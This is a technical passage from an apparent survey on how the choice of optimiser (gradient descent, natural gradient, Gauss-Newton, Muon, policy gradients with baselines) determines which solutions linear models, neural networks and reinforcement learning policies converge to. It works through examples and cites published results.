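When w = φ², gradient descent moves w in proportion to w, so small weights barely move, which can be useful. In the earlier example, the model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on the single example (1, 2) with target 1. If both weights start at 0.0001 and the programmer stores each as a square, each weight grows at every step by a percentage proportional to its input. The second input is twice the first, so by the time w₁ has grown by a factor of 70, w₂ has grown by a factor of about 70², or nearly 5,000. Training ends at about (0.007, 0.496), a nearly sparse solution that gives the first input almost no weight.

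The table compares this with the natural gradient, assuming very small steps. The population Fisher averages over all the inputs the model might receive, while the sample Fisher averages over only the training inputs. In this example, the two entries of a new input are uncorrelated and their squares average 1 and 4.

| Method | Weights stored directly | Weights stored as squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.20, 0.40) | (0.01, 0.50) |
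| Natural gradient, population Fisher | (0.50, 0.25) | (0.50, 0.25) |
| Natural gradient, sample Fisher | (0.20, 0.40) | (0.01, 0.50) |

With the population Fisher, the two columns agree, as the invariance requires. The drawback is that no choice of parameterisation can steer this method towards a sparse solution.

Deeper versions of the same trick strengthen the bias. Earlier proofs show that when each weight of a linear classifier is a product of L factors, one from each layer of a "diagonal network", gradient descent maximises a margin in which the weights' size is measured by the 2/L-norm. For L of two or more, this favours sparse classifiers. Similarly, when the unknown is a matrix written as a product of matrices, gradient descent tends to find a matrix of low rank, even though the loss has no term that favours low rank.

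### Experiments with deep linear models

Kerekes and colleagues tested how the natural gradient affects these biases. They chose linear models because they could compute the exact natural gradient for them, and because the theory of gradient descent on such models is well developed.

For classification, the natural gradient provably does not maximise a margin in any fixed norm. If someone rescales one input, the natural gradient rescales the matching weight to compensate, which a maximum-margin classifier does not do. Suppose there are at least as many weights as examples. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label, and let the example's score be the log-odds of that label. The loss falls at a rate of 1 − p as the score rises, and the Fisher information for the score is p(1 − p). The natural gradient divides the first by the second, so the score rises at a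 rate of 1/p, which approaches one as p does. All the training examples therefore end up with nearly the same score, as if the model had fitted the labels +1 and −1 by least squares. Gradient descent instead gives the most weight to the examples with the lowest scores, so its final classifier depends mainly on the few hardest examples.

Their main classification experiment used inputs with 1,000 entries, of which only 20 affected the label. When there were fewer examples than entries, gradient descent on two- and three-layer diagonal networks reached up to 90% accuracy on new data, while the natural gradient with the sample Fisher did no better than chance. The natural gradient was still worse when there were more examples than entries. Using the population Fisher, which they estimated from a much larger set of inputs, recovered much of the lost accuracy but still did not match gradient descent.

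The chance-level result is worse than their theory suggests. They show that one standard choice of natural-gradient step leads to the least-squares classifier with the smallest weights, which should do somewhat better than chance on data like these. When the Fisher matrix is singular, many steps satisfy Fd = −g, and the method of choosing among them may explain part of the failure.

The second task was to fill in the missing entries of a matrix of rank 5. When gradient descent trains a product UV to match one observed entry, it changes a row of U and a column of V, which changes every entry in the same row and column of the product. Information spreads this way from observed entries to unobserved ones. Kerekes and colleagues treated all the entries as outputs of the model, which makes the Fisher matrix for the entries a multiple of the identity. The natural gradient then changes only the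 observed entries, however many factors the product has. In the experiments, gradient descent with two or more layers recovered the matrix from a small number of entries. The natural gradient fitted the observed entries but learned nothing about the rest, and an extensive search over settings found no exception.

Writing a matrix as a product also changes the distribution of its starting values, which could have explained the result. To check, they gave two- and three-layer models the starting distribution of deeper ones and trained them with gradient descent. This made a negligible difference, so the bias comes from the training steps. The experiments show that models learn qualitatively different things, but on problems designed to have sparse or low-rank answers.

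### Why the two Fisher matrices lead to different solutions

In the table, the sample Fisher gave the same solutions as gradient descent. For linear regression, Amari and colleagues explain why. The sample Fisher is proportional to XᵀX, where the rows of X are the training inputs. With more weights than examples this matrix has no inverse, so practitioners add a small multiple of the identity, known as damping. The step then contains the product

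$$(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top=X^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

and the right-hand side is always a combination of the training inputs. The updates therefore stay in the span of the training inputs, as gradient descent's do, so the sample Fisher changes the path and the speed but not the destination. The population Fisher includes information about directions that the training inputs do not cover, so its inverse can move the weights out of their span.

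This also limits the invariance. With the sample Fisher, the output on the training example in the table changes in the same way during training whether the programmer stores weights or their square roots. The outputs on other inputs still depend on that choice, because the matrix contains no information about those inputs.

Researchers can estimate the population Fisher from unlabelled inputs. Amari and colleagues proved that a number of inputs proportional to the number of weights is enough for any fixed accuracy. A language model has billions of weights, so an estimate without further assumptions could take billions of inputs.

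### When the natural gradient predicts better

Gradient descent from zero fits the training data with the shortest possible weight vector, while the natural gradient with the population Fisher fits the data with the function whose squared output is smallest on average over the population. Amari and colleagues worked out which solution predicts better for a linear model with γ > 1 times as many weights as training examples, where both numbers are very large and the labels have noise of variance σ².

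The error on new inputs splits into bias and variance. If we collected fresh labels for the same training inputs many times and trained a model on each set, bias would be the error of the average model, and variance would be the scatter of the individual models around it.

No preconditioner in the class considered can bring the variance below σ²/(γ − 1), and the inverse population Fisher achieves this value. When the natural gradient fits a wrong label, it changes the function near that example and leaves it nearly unchanged elsewhere, so memorised noise does little harm. A misspecified model, one that cannot represent the true function, benefits in the same way, because the part of the function it can't express acts like additional noise in the labels.

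The bias depends on the true weights. If they tend to be large in some directions and small in others, the best preconditioner takes proportionally larger steps in the directions where they are large. Gradient descent is therefore best when the true weights are about equally large in every direction. The natural gradient is best when they are largest in the directions where the inputs vary least, a case Amari and colleagues call misalignment. The point between these cases where one method overtakes the other depends on the distribution of the inputs. Nobody knows the true weights in advance, so no preconditioner is best for every problem.

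Damping and early stopping both affect whether the natural gradient or gradient descent predicts better. Increasing the damping moves the natural gradient towards gradient descent, which can lower the bias but raise the variance, and an intermediate setting sometimes beats both methods. Variance grows throughout training, so stopping early can prevent the high variance that the natural gradient would otherwise reduce. Gradient descent may then predict better, even when it would have predicted worse at convergence.

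Amari and colleagues checked these predictions on small neural networks. A teacher network labelled images of digits or everyday objects, and a two-layer student network learned to reproduce its outputs. They estimated the population Fisher from 100,000 unlabelled images and measured test error once the training error had fallen below 0.2% of its starting value. As they added noise to the labels, test error rose for both methods, but faster for gradient descent. The natural gradient also had lower test error when the teacher was a deeper network that had trained for long enough, and when the teacher was constructed to be misaligned. With fewer unlabelled images, its results moved towards those of gradient descent, as the theory predicts. The test is limited because the students were small and trained on full batches, but the optimisers produced models that differed in the expected direction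 at nearly the same training loss.

### Exact Gauss–Newton in larger networks

Most attempts to apply the natural gradient to larger networks use the Gauss–Newton method. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of JᵀHJ, where J contains the slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the squared loss and the usual language-modelling loss, JᵀHJ equals the sample Fisher. Newton's method also includes the curvature of the model itself.

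With the squared loss and very small steps, gradient descent reduces the vector of training errors e at the rate JJᵀe, where J is the Jacobian of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. Each eigenvector of JJᵀ is a pattern of errors, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which that pattern shrinks. If J has full row rank, Gauss–Newton replaces JJᵀ with the identity, so all the patterns shrink at the same rate. Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*, argue that this explains why Gauss–Newton often trains faster than Newton's method, which doesn't equalise the rates.

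The change affects more than speed whenever training stops before the errors reach zero. Suppose two error patterns start at equal size, with eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1. When the total squared error has halved, 71% of each pattern remains under Gauss–Newton, while under gradient descent 18% of the first and 98% of the second remain. Neural networks trained by gradient descent typically fit smooth, slowly varying patterns first, a tendency known as spectral bias. If the fine detail in the labels is mostly noise, stopping early filters it out, and Gauss–Newton loses this benefit.

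In *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of optimiser affects grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to do well on new data. They trained networks on handwritten digits, scaling up the starting weights to produce this delay. A damped version of Gauss–Newton shortened the delay but ended with lower test accuracy than first-order methods such as AdamW. Switching to a first-order method partway through restored the accuracy. They suggest that Gauss–Newton stays close to the "lazy" regime, where a network behaves like a linear model around its starting weights and hardly changes its internal features.

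Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence for this in *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization*. Earlier experiments had used approximations or heavy damping, so nobody could tell whether their results came from Gauss–Newton itself. They used networks whose layers can be run backwards, which made exact updates practical in models of up to 147 million weights. On a fixed set of 1,024 images, Gauss–Newton trained much faster than Adam and SGD. On the full datasets, in batches of 1,024, it progressed quickly at first and then stalled, even on the training loss. Each update fitted its own batch very closely without producing features that helped with the next batch. Gauss–Newton changed the weights a good deal but left the internal representations close to their starting state, while Adam changed the representations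 substantially. Smaller learning rates and weight decay did not help.

Gauss–Newton also ended with a higher training loss than Adam, so this is not a case of equally good solutions behaving differently. The result also concerns the sample Fisher of a single batch, whereas Amari and colleagues expected the population version to leave the lazy regime more readily, since it allows large weight changes that barely affect the outputs.

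The method looks faster in experiments on language models. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, trained models of up to 150 million parameters to the same validation loss with extremely large batches. Gauss–Newton took 54 steps, and a version of it that ignored the interactions between layers took 78. SOAP, which runs AdamW along the directions that Shampoo identifies, took 292, and Muon took about 16 times as many steps as Gauss–Newton. Each Gauss–Newton step takes a lot of computation, because it contains many smaller Muon steps that solve the Gauss–Newton problem approximately.

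The batch sizes may explain why this method kept improving where Buffelli and colleagues' method stalled. A batch of 1,024 images puts about 10,000 constraints on 147 million weights, so a network can fit it almost perfectly without learning anything general. A batch of 240 million words or word fragments, which Abreu and colleagues used for the 54-step run, is much harder to fit that way. Abreu and colleagues did not test whether their models behaved differently once they reached the same validation loss, so their result is about speed.

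### The approximations people use

A full Fisher matrix for a model with a billion parameters would have a billion billion entries. K-FAC, a well-known approximation, treats layers separately and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. Researchers also interpret Shampoo as an approximation to the Gauss–Newton matrix, and Muon is closely related to Shampoo. These methods speed up training at scale. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), from NVIDIA, reports that SOAP and Muon consistently outperformed AdamW on models with several billion parameters.

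The theory of the exact natural gradient does not automatically carry over to approximations such as Muon and SOAP, and a result about exact Gauss–Newton, good or bad, is weak evidence about them. The approximations depend on how a programmer divides the weights into layers and matrices, so they lack the full invariance and keep some of the biases from the parameterisation. They may also be closer to the population Fisher than the exact sample matrix is, because, as Amari and colleagues point out, an accurate structural assumption allows a better estimate from the same data.

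Quasi-Newton methods instead estimate curvature from how the gradient changed over recent steps. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared one of them, L-BFGS, with SGD using four small networks and images of handwritten digits. They trained each network from 75 random starts per optimiser and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. Then they searched for low-loss paths through the space of weights between pairs of solutions. In three of the four networks, the best paths between L-BFGS solutions crossed higher loss barriers than those between SGD solutions. The L-BFGS weights were also more spread out.

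These differences persisted when Yu and Morozov stopped each run at its lowest test loss, where the two methods performed about equally well. With longer training, L-BFGS reached a much lower training loss and overfitted. The comparison can't isolate the effect of geometry because SGD used batches of 64 images, while L-BFGS used the whole training set and searched for the best length of every step. The noise in SGD's gradients could therefore account for much of the difference. They also compared weights and losses, not predictions on individual images, so the networks may still behave alike.

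### Is a preconditioner just another way to write the model?

One objection to crediting the optimiser with anything is that rewriting a model can do what a preconditioner does. Let w = Aφ for a fixed invertible matrix A, and run gradient descent on φ with learning rate η. If g is the gradient with respect to w, the gradient with respect to φ is Aᵀg, so φ changes by −ηAᵀg and w changes by −ηAAᵀg. Gradient descent on the rewritten model is therefore identical to preconditioned descent on the original with P = AAᵀ, and every fixed, positive definite P can be written this way. For example, using the preconditioner diag(4, 1) is the same as writing w₁ as 2φ₁, leaving w₂ unchanged, and running ordinary gradient descent.

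The equivalence can also hold when P changes with the weights. Power-propagation, a method for training sparse networks, stores each weight as w = φ|φ|^(α−1) with α above one. Gradient descent with small steps then changes w by

$$-\eta\,\alpha^2\,|w|^{\,2-2/\alpha}\,g$$

Pascanu and colleagues recast this rule as a sparsity-inducing preconditioner with |w|^β on its diagonal, where β corresponds to 2 − 2/α. When α = 2, β is 1 and the method multiplies each slope by the size of its weight, as in the example of weights stored as squares. With the preconditioner, the model doesn't have to compute powers each time it runs.

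The objection does not apply to every optimiser. If P depends on several weights at once, there may be no change of variables with the same number of variables that reproduces it. Adam's rescaling also depends on past gradients, so a fixed change of variables cannot reproduce it. Pascanu and colleagues use the word "duality" informally and leave open how far the correspondence holds.

Where it does hold, they reply that some biases are easier to build into the optimiser or take less computation there. Their other argument, about pretrained models whose architecture is already fixed, is weaker than it looks, because a programmer can convert a pretrained model to Power-propagation's variables by setting φ to the signed α-th root of w, which leaves every output unchanged. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam? (2025)* shows that a change of variables can even correct Adam's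 sensitivity to rotations of the data, so that the trained networks generalise equally well however the data is rotated, as networks trained by gradient descent already do.

The objection accepts that the bias exists and disputes only where it comes from. Rewriting the model in new variables produces a bias only if the optimiser responds to the change. Pascanu and colleagues note that Power-propagation loses much of its effect under ordinary Adam, which enlarges the small slopes meant to keep small weights in place, so its inventors had to modify the optimiser as well. The exact natural gradient with a full-rank Fisher matrix would cancel the effect completely in the limit of small steps.

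## Proofs about which policy reinforcement learning reaches

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent chooses actions and receives rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward the agent earns when it chooses actions with those probabilities. The loss is therefore the expected reward with a minus sign. Several policies can earn the highest possible reward, just as several sets of weights can fit the same training data, and the optimiser may determine which of these policies the agent learns.

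### Two gradients for a policy

Take a single state and a short list of actions, where action a always pays r(a). A softmax policy stores a score θ(a) for each action and chooses a with probability p(a), which is e^θ(a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. If J is the expected reward, its slope in one score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(a)}=p(a)\,\big(r(a)-J\big)$$

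The plain policy gradient changes each score in proportion to this slope. An action's score rises if its reward is above the policy's current average, and it rises faster the more often the policy already chooses that action.

The natural policy gradient multiplies the slopes by the inverse Fisher information matrix. For a softmax policy with one state, this matrix is F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and the list of slopes is exactly Fr. The inverse therefore cancels F and leaves r. (Strictly, F has no inverse, because adding the same number to every score changes no probability, but all the possible answers give the same policy.) Each score now rises at the rate of its action's reward, however rare the action is, so after time t

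$$p_t(a)\;\propto\;p_0(a)\,e^{\,t\,r(a)}$$

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) describes the natural policy gradient as the prototype for TRPO and PPO, two widely used training methods.

### Three actions, two of them equally good

Suppose three actions give rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the policy starts by choosing them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and training uses exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Any policy that never chooses the third action gets the maximum reward of 1.

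The natural policy gradient multiplies the probabilities of the first two actions by the same factor, eᵗ, then rescales all three probabilities to sum to one. The first action therefore stays three times as likely as the second throughout training, and the policy ends at (0.75, 0.25, 0). For a single state, the step size does not change this result, because several small multiplications have the same effect as one large one.

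Under the plain gradient, the first two actions both pay p₃ more than the average, where p₃ is the probability of the third action. Their scores rise at the rates p₁p₃ and p₂p₃, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}=(p_1-p_2)\,p_3$$

The first action starts ahead, so its lead keeps growing. Whether the ratio p₁/p₂ grows without limit depends on how fast p₃ disappears. The rate of change of p₃ is −p₃² times a number that never exceeds 2, so p₃ is always at least 1/(5 + 2t). The integral of this bound over time is infinite, and p₁ − p₂ never drops below its starting value of 0.4, so p₁/p₂ grows without limit and the policy tends to (1, 0, 0).

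Both methods reach full reward, but with different policies. The next table gives the ratio p₁/p₂ for each method at equal reward during training, which corresponds to comparing networks at matched loss. It also includes a third method, plain gradient ascent on the probabilities instead of the scores.

| Expected reward | Natural gradient | Plain gradient on scores | Plain gradient on probabilities |
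|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (start) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 0.999 | 3 | 31 | 2.3 |
| 1 (limit) | 3 | no limit | 2.3 |

*Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026) describes the plain method in this third form. The gradient with respect to the probabilities is (1, 1, 0). Because the probabilities must add up to one, the policy moves along (1, 1, −2) until the third probability reaches zero, at (0.7, 0.3, 0). The policy that the plain gradient reaches therefore depends on how the programmer stores it, just as the result depended on storage for the linear models whose weights were stored as squares.

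The methods also differ greatly in speed. The natural gradient reaches a reward of 0.99 at about t = 3 and 0.999 at about t = 6, while the plain gradient on scores reaches them at about t = 57 and t = 530. The result that the first action takes over completely therefore describes extremely long training, much like the maximum-margin theorems. But the ratio has more than tripled by the time the reward reaches 0.99, so the difference appears before the limit.

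The split between equally good actions matters if circumstances change after training. If the first action stopped giving any reward, the natural gradient's policy would still get a reward of 0.25, and the plain gradient's policy would get almost nothing. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the same kind of drift for the training of language models, where a question can have many correct answers and the reward doesn't depend on how the model divides its probability among them. The paper also proves that if any of the answers may stop working, up to a fixed number, an even split over the correct ones guarantees the most remaining reward. By that standard, neither gradient reaches the best policy in the example, though the natural gradient comes closer.

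### The optimal policy nearest the start

The 3:1 split is an instance of a general theorem. In most problems, an action also affects which states the agent meets later. The natural policy gradient then uses each action's advantage, which is the extra total reward the agent can expect from taking that action now and following its current policy afterwards, rather than following the policy from the start. The total discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. In continuous time, the probability of action a in state s grows at a rate proportional to that probability times the action's advantage.

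Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this process converges to the optimal policy nearest the starting policy, as measured by the Kakade divergence. The divergence of a policy π from the starting policy π₀ is the average of log(π/π₀) over actions drawn from π in each state, averaged over states, with each state weighted by the discounted share of time spent there under π. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a starting policy that gives every action some probability, and that the agent visits every state.

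The proof rests on a fact about the whole path. At every time t, the natural gradient's policy π_t is the one that maximises

$$R(\pi)-\tfrac1t\,D(\pi,\pi_0)$$

where R is the expected discounted reward and D is the Kakade divergence. Compare π_t with any optimal policy π′. Since π_t maximises this expression, π′ can't score higher on it. But π′ earns at least as much reward, so its divergence from the start must be at least as large as that of π_t. The policy is therefore never farther from the start than any optimal policy is. As t grows, the divergence term fades and the reward tends to its maximum, so the limit is itself optimal and no other optimal policy is nearer.

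With one state, the optimal policy nearest the starting policy keeps the starting proportions among the optimal actions. In the three-action example, this policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0), and its divergence from the starting policy is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. The plain gradient converges to (1, 0, 0), which has a divergence of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51.

When decisions follow one another, the proportions can change. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 at once, while action B leads to a second choice between an option with a reward of 1 and an option with no reward. All the probabilities start at ½, and discounting is negligible. B is as good as A for an agent that makes the second choice well, but while the agent is still learning that choice, B has a lower expected reward, so A becomes more likely relative to B. By the time the agent has learned the second choice, the policy has probability ⅔ on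 A and ⅓ on B. The theorem predicts the same numbers, because a policy that often chooses B also has to change its behaviour at the second choice, which moves it farther from the starting policy. The natural gradient therefore mildly favours options that the starting policy already handles well.

Many training methods subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often the starting one. Müller and Cayci note that the penalised problem has exactly one solution, so any optimiser that reaches it ends with the same policy. In the three-action example, that policy keeps the 3:1 ratio. The choice of optimiser can therefore change the final policy only if there is no penalty, or if training stops before reaching the penalised optimum.

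No comparable theorem identifies, in general, which policy the plain gradient converges to. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the plain gradient's reward converges to the maximum, with the gap shrinking like 1/t after t steps. When several actions tie for best, the proof tracks only their total probability, so it does not determine how that probability is divided among them.

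### High entropy in actor-critic methods

Müller and Cayci's theorem assumes exact advantages, which an agent rarely has. Actor-critic methods estimate them. One part of the program, the critic, learns from experience how much total reward follows each action. Another part, the actor, uses these estimates to update the policy. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, studied a simple version in which the actor adds a multiple of the critic's estimates to its scores. When the policy stores a separate score for every state and action, this is the natural policy gradient with estimated values.

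The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities. Among the optimal policies, the one with the highest entropy chooses evenly among the optimal actions in every state. Hu and colleagues start from a policy that gives all actions equal probability. They proved that, with high probability, at every step of training the divergence of this highest-entropy policy from the current one is at most

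$$\ln k+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where k is the number of actions. If the current policy stopped choosing an optimal action altogether in a state that the highest-entropy policy visits, the divergence would be infinite, so the bound rules this out. Nothing in the algorithm rewards entropy or forces the agent to explore. The bias itself keeps the agent trying enough actions for the critic to learn from a single unbroken run of experience.

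The bound is too loose to identify the final policy. In the example with A and B, the highest-entropy policy would choose each half the time, whereas the exact natural gradient ends at ⅔ and ⅓, well within the bound. Far larger departures are also allowed. For a typical discount factor of 0.99, the second term alone is 10,000, so an optimal action could become so rare that no agent would ever take it. The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, and the run length required to come within ε of the highest reward grows like 1/ε¹⁶. It establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its strength in practice.

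### Equal reward before the end

When one action is strictly best, training with either the plain or the natural gradient eventually produces a policy that chooses it every time, but the two policies can differ greatly along the way. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the current probabilities are 0.05, 0.75 and 0.2. The plain gradient raises the second action's score more than nine times as fast as the best action's, because the policy chooses the second action much more often. The expected reward rises while the probability of the best action falls. Under the natural gradient, the best action's score always rises fastest, so its probability never falls.

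In an experiment in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, a policy trained with exact plain gradients came close to the optimum within 100 steps when its starting probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy first moved towards a worse action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this delay can be exponentially long. For any small ε, they constructed a problem with a single state where the starting policy needs at most six tries on average to produce a best response. During training with exact plain gradients, this average grows until it is exponential in 1/√ε, even though the reward keeps improving. The gradient almost vanishes when best responses are this rare, so the number of steps needed to bring the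 reward within ε of its maximum is exponential too. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy does not help, because it has to be weak to allow a near-optimal policy, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best response has become extremely rare.

The exact natural-gradient path avoids the problem. The reward and the probability of a best response only increase along this path, and the remaining gap is at most the logarithm of the starting number of tries, divided by t. Huang and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient steps can approximate this path if the penalty is strong and its reference is repeatedly reset to the current policy.

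The plain gradient and the natural gradient both find the best response in the limit, so there they differ only in speed. But if training with the plain gradient stops on the plateau, the resulting policy almost never produces the best response. At the same level of reward, the natural gradient's policy produces it at least as often as it did at the start of training. The theorem describes a worst case, and the researchers chose the problem to make the plain gradient fail.

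### When the agent has to sample its rewards

All the results for the plain and natural gradients so far use exact gradients, which require knowing the reward of every action. A real agent observes only the reward of the action it chose. It can still form an estimate of each action's reward that is correct on average, by dividing the chosen action's reward by the probability of choosing it and counting zero for the others. The natural gradient then adds ηr(a)/p(a) to the chosen action's score, where η is the learning rate, and leaves the other scores unchanged.

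Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.5, the policy starts at even odds, and η is 1. If the agent chooses the worse action first, that action's score rises by 0.5/0.5 = 1 and its probability rises to 0.73. If the agent keeps choosing it, the probability rises to 0.84, and then to 0.91. The chance of never choosing the better action is the product of all these probabilities, 0.5 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 and so on. The factors approach one so quickly that the product settles at about 0.24, which means the agent never tries the better action in almost a quarter of runs.

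Mei and colleagues proved this in general. With sampled actions and positive rewards, the natural policy gradient has some chance of settling permanently on any action, however poor. Under the plain gradient, the policy converges in probability to the best action. They assume a single best action and rewards observed without noise.

They introduced the committal rate to explain the difference. It describes how quickly the policy becomes certain of an action a if the agent happens to choose a at every step. If p_t(a) is the probability that the policy gives a after t updates, the committal rate is the largest power α for which 1 − p_t(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. For the natural gradient it is infinite, because the score grows by at least a fixed amount at each step, so 1 − p_t(a) shrinks exponentially. For the plain gradient it is 1, because each step contains a factor of 1 − p_t(a)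 and so becomes smaller as the policy becomes more certain.

A rate of 1 is the boundary. The chance of choosing a for ever is the product of all the p_t(a), which is positive only if the sum of 1 − p_t(a) is finite. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so under the plain gradient the agent is certain to try something else eventually. The sum of 1/t^k is finite for any k above 1, so an agent with such a rate can choose a for ever. Mei and colleagues therefore proved that a committal rate of at most 1 for every worse action is necessary for reaching the best policy with certainty. This condition isn't sufficient, because a method that never changes the policy has a committal rate of zero and learns nothing.

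They also derived a trade-off between speed and reliability. It applies to methods that respond equally aggressively to the best action and to at least one worse one, and that never leave the best action more likely than it would be if the agent had chosen it every time. Such a method can either reach the best policy with certainty, with the gap shrinking no faster than 1/t, or converge faster but sometimes fail. The aggressiveness that makes the natural method far faster with exact gradients also causes its failures when it learns from samples.

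Mei and colleagues suggest that this explains why practitioners often have to train the same agent from several random seeds. Running just a few copies and keeping the best one also solves the problem. If each run fails a quarter of the time, five independent runs all fail about once in a thousand attempts.

Unlike in the three-action example, the two methods don't reach the same loss here, because an agent stuck on the worse action earns 0.5 instead of 1. The comparison therefore shows that one optimiser sometimes fails to solve the problem, not that an optimiser selects among equally good solutions.

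Sampling also affects which of several equally good actions the agent settles on. In the earlier example, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and the starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With a learning rate of 1, a single early choice of the second action adds 1/0.2 = 5 to its score and raises its probability to 0.97. The chance that the agent never chooses anything else afterwards is about 96%. Such a run earns full reward with a policy of (0, 1, 0), whereas exact gradients preserve the 3:1 split between the first two actions. The theorem about the nearest optimal policy therefore has little bearing on an agent that updates on single samples with large steps. The actor-critic method of Hu and colleagues stays within its bound because the critic gathers a lot of experience before each update and the actor takes small steps.

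### How a baseline changes the outcome

Most implementations subtract a number b, the baseline, from each reward before computing the update. The exact gradient is the same for any b, because the subtraction changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. When the gradient is estimated from sampled actions, though, the natural gradient's step becomes η(r(a) − b)/p(a), so the sampled action gains probability if its reward is above b and loses probability if its reward is below b.

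In the example with rewards 1 and 0.5, a baseline of 0.75 removes the danger because every choice moves the policy toward the better action. Choosing the better action raises its score, and choosing the worse one lowers its score. With b = 0, any action the agent chooses becomes more likely, even the worse one.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that the variance of the gradient estimates doesn't fully explain how a baseline affects learning. Researchers had mostly thought of baselines as a way to reduce this variance. The variance is quadratic in the baseline b, with its minimum at b\*, so baselines equally far above and below b\* give equal variance. For two actions with rewards 1 and 0, they proved that the natural gradient can settle on the worse action if b is more than 1 below b\*, and that it converges in probability to the better action if b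 is within 1 of b\* on either side.

They also trained 100 policies for 200 steps on this two-action problem with a baseline of −1, so that even the worthless action appeared to give a reward of 1. The share of runs that converged to the worthless action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22% across the three sizes tested.

The baseline with the lowest variance can also lead the policy to settle on a worse action. Chung and colleagues used three actions with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best action less than 1% of the time. When the lowest-variance baseline falls below 0.7, choosing the second-best action makes the policy more likely to choose it again. They ran the natural gradient 15 times with each baseline. Some runs with the lowest-variance baseline, and some with a baseline 0.5 lower, ended on the second-best action, while every run with a baseline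 0.5 higher found the best one. They proved that, on this problem, the lowest-variance baseline has a positive probability of not reaching the best action, while any baseline between 0.7 and 1 always reaches it, despite its higher variance.

Similar differences appeared in a simulated building of four rooms, where the agent could collect rewards of 0.3 or 0.6 in the nearer rooms or cross them to collect 1 in the farthest. Agents with low baselines settled on a fixed route sooner and earned less. With a baseline 1 below b\*, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. High baselines led to higher rewards, but the agents kept varying their actions and never quite reached the optimum. Chung and colleagues gave the agents exact values for every action, which isolates the effect of the baseline but makes learning easier than usual.

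A common baseline is J, the policy's current expected reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient with this baseline is certain to reach the best action, even when rewards are noisy. As the policy becomes nearly certain of an action, J approaches that action's reward, r(a), so r(a) − J tends to zero and the steps shrink. This lowers the committal rate from infinity to exactly 1. The variance of the estimates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so reduced variance can't explain why the method reaches the best action.

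Reaching the best policy can still take a long time. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. The rewards were very noisy, and the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action. It took about eight million steps to move away from that action. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the true value of J. When rewards are noisy, the learning rate in the proof depends on the true average reward of the chosen action as well, which a real agent would have to estimate.

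One run can therefore succeed where another fails even if both use the same norm and differ only in their baselines. If an experiment compares the natural and plain gradients with different baselines, researchers can't attribute a difference in outcome to geometry alone. Changing how the agent collects its experience can also remove the failures. Chung and colleagues proved this for an agent that draws its actions from a separate distribution and corrects its estimates accordingly. If no action's probability in that distribution shrinks as fast as 1/√t, the natural gradient converges in probability to the best action with any bounded baseline.

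## Small networks: which features are learned first, and which shortcuts are kept

In the three-action example, the plain policy gradient made the more probable of two equally good actions even more probable. Gradient descent has a similar effect on small networks that learn from labelled examples. The network learns patterns fastest when they are strongly linked to the labels, so it passes through a series of simple approximations before it fits the details. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Muon and Adam weaken it, and the evidence is divided on whether that improves predictions.

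### One component at a time, or all at once

The effect is easiest to see in a network that multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another, with nothing in between. Such a network computes only linear functions, but training it is a nonlinear problem. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, with spectral descent, the simplified form of Muon, on this network.

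The linear map that fits the data is a sum of components, one for each singular value of its matrix. A component's singular value, s, is its target strength. In the idealised case, the starting weights are tiny and line up with these components, so each component is learned independently. If a component's weights in the network's two matrices are u and v, its current strength is σ = uv, and it contributes ½(s − σ)² to the loss.

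Gradient flow changes u at the rate v(s − σ) and v at the rate u(s − σ). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=2\sigma(s-\sigma)$$

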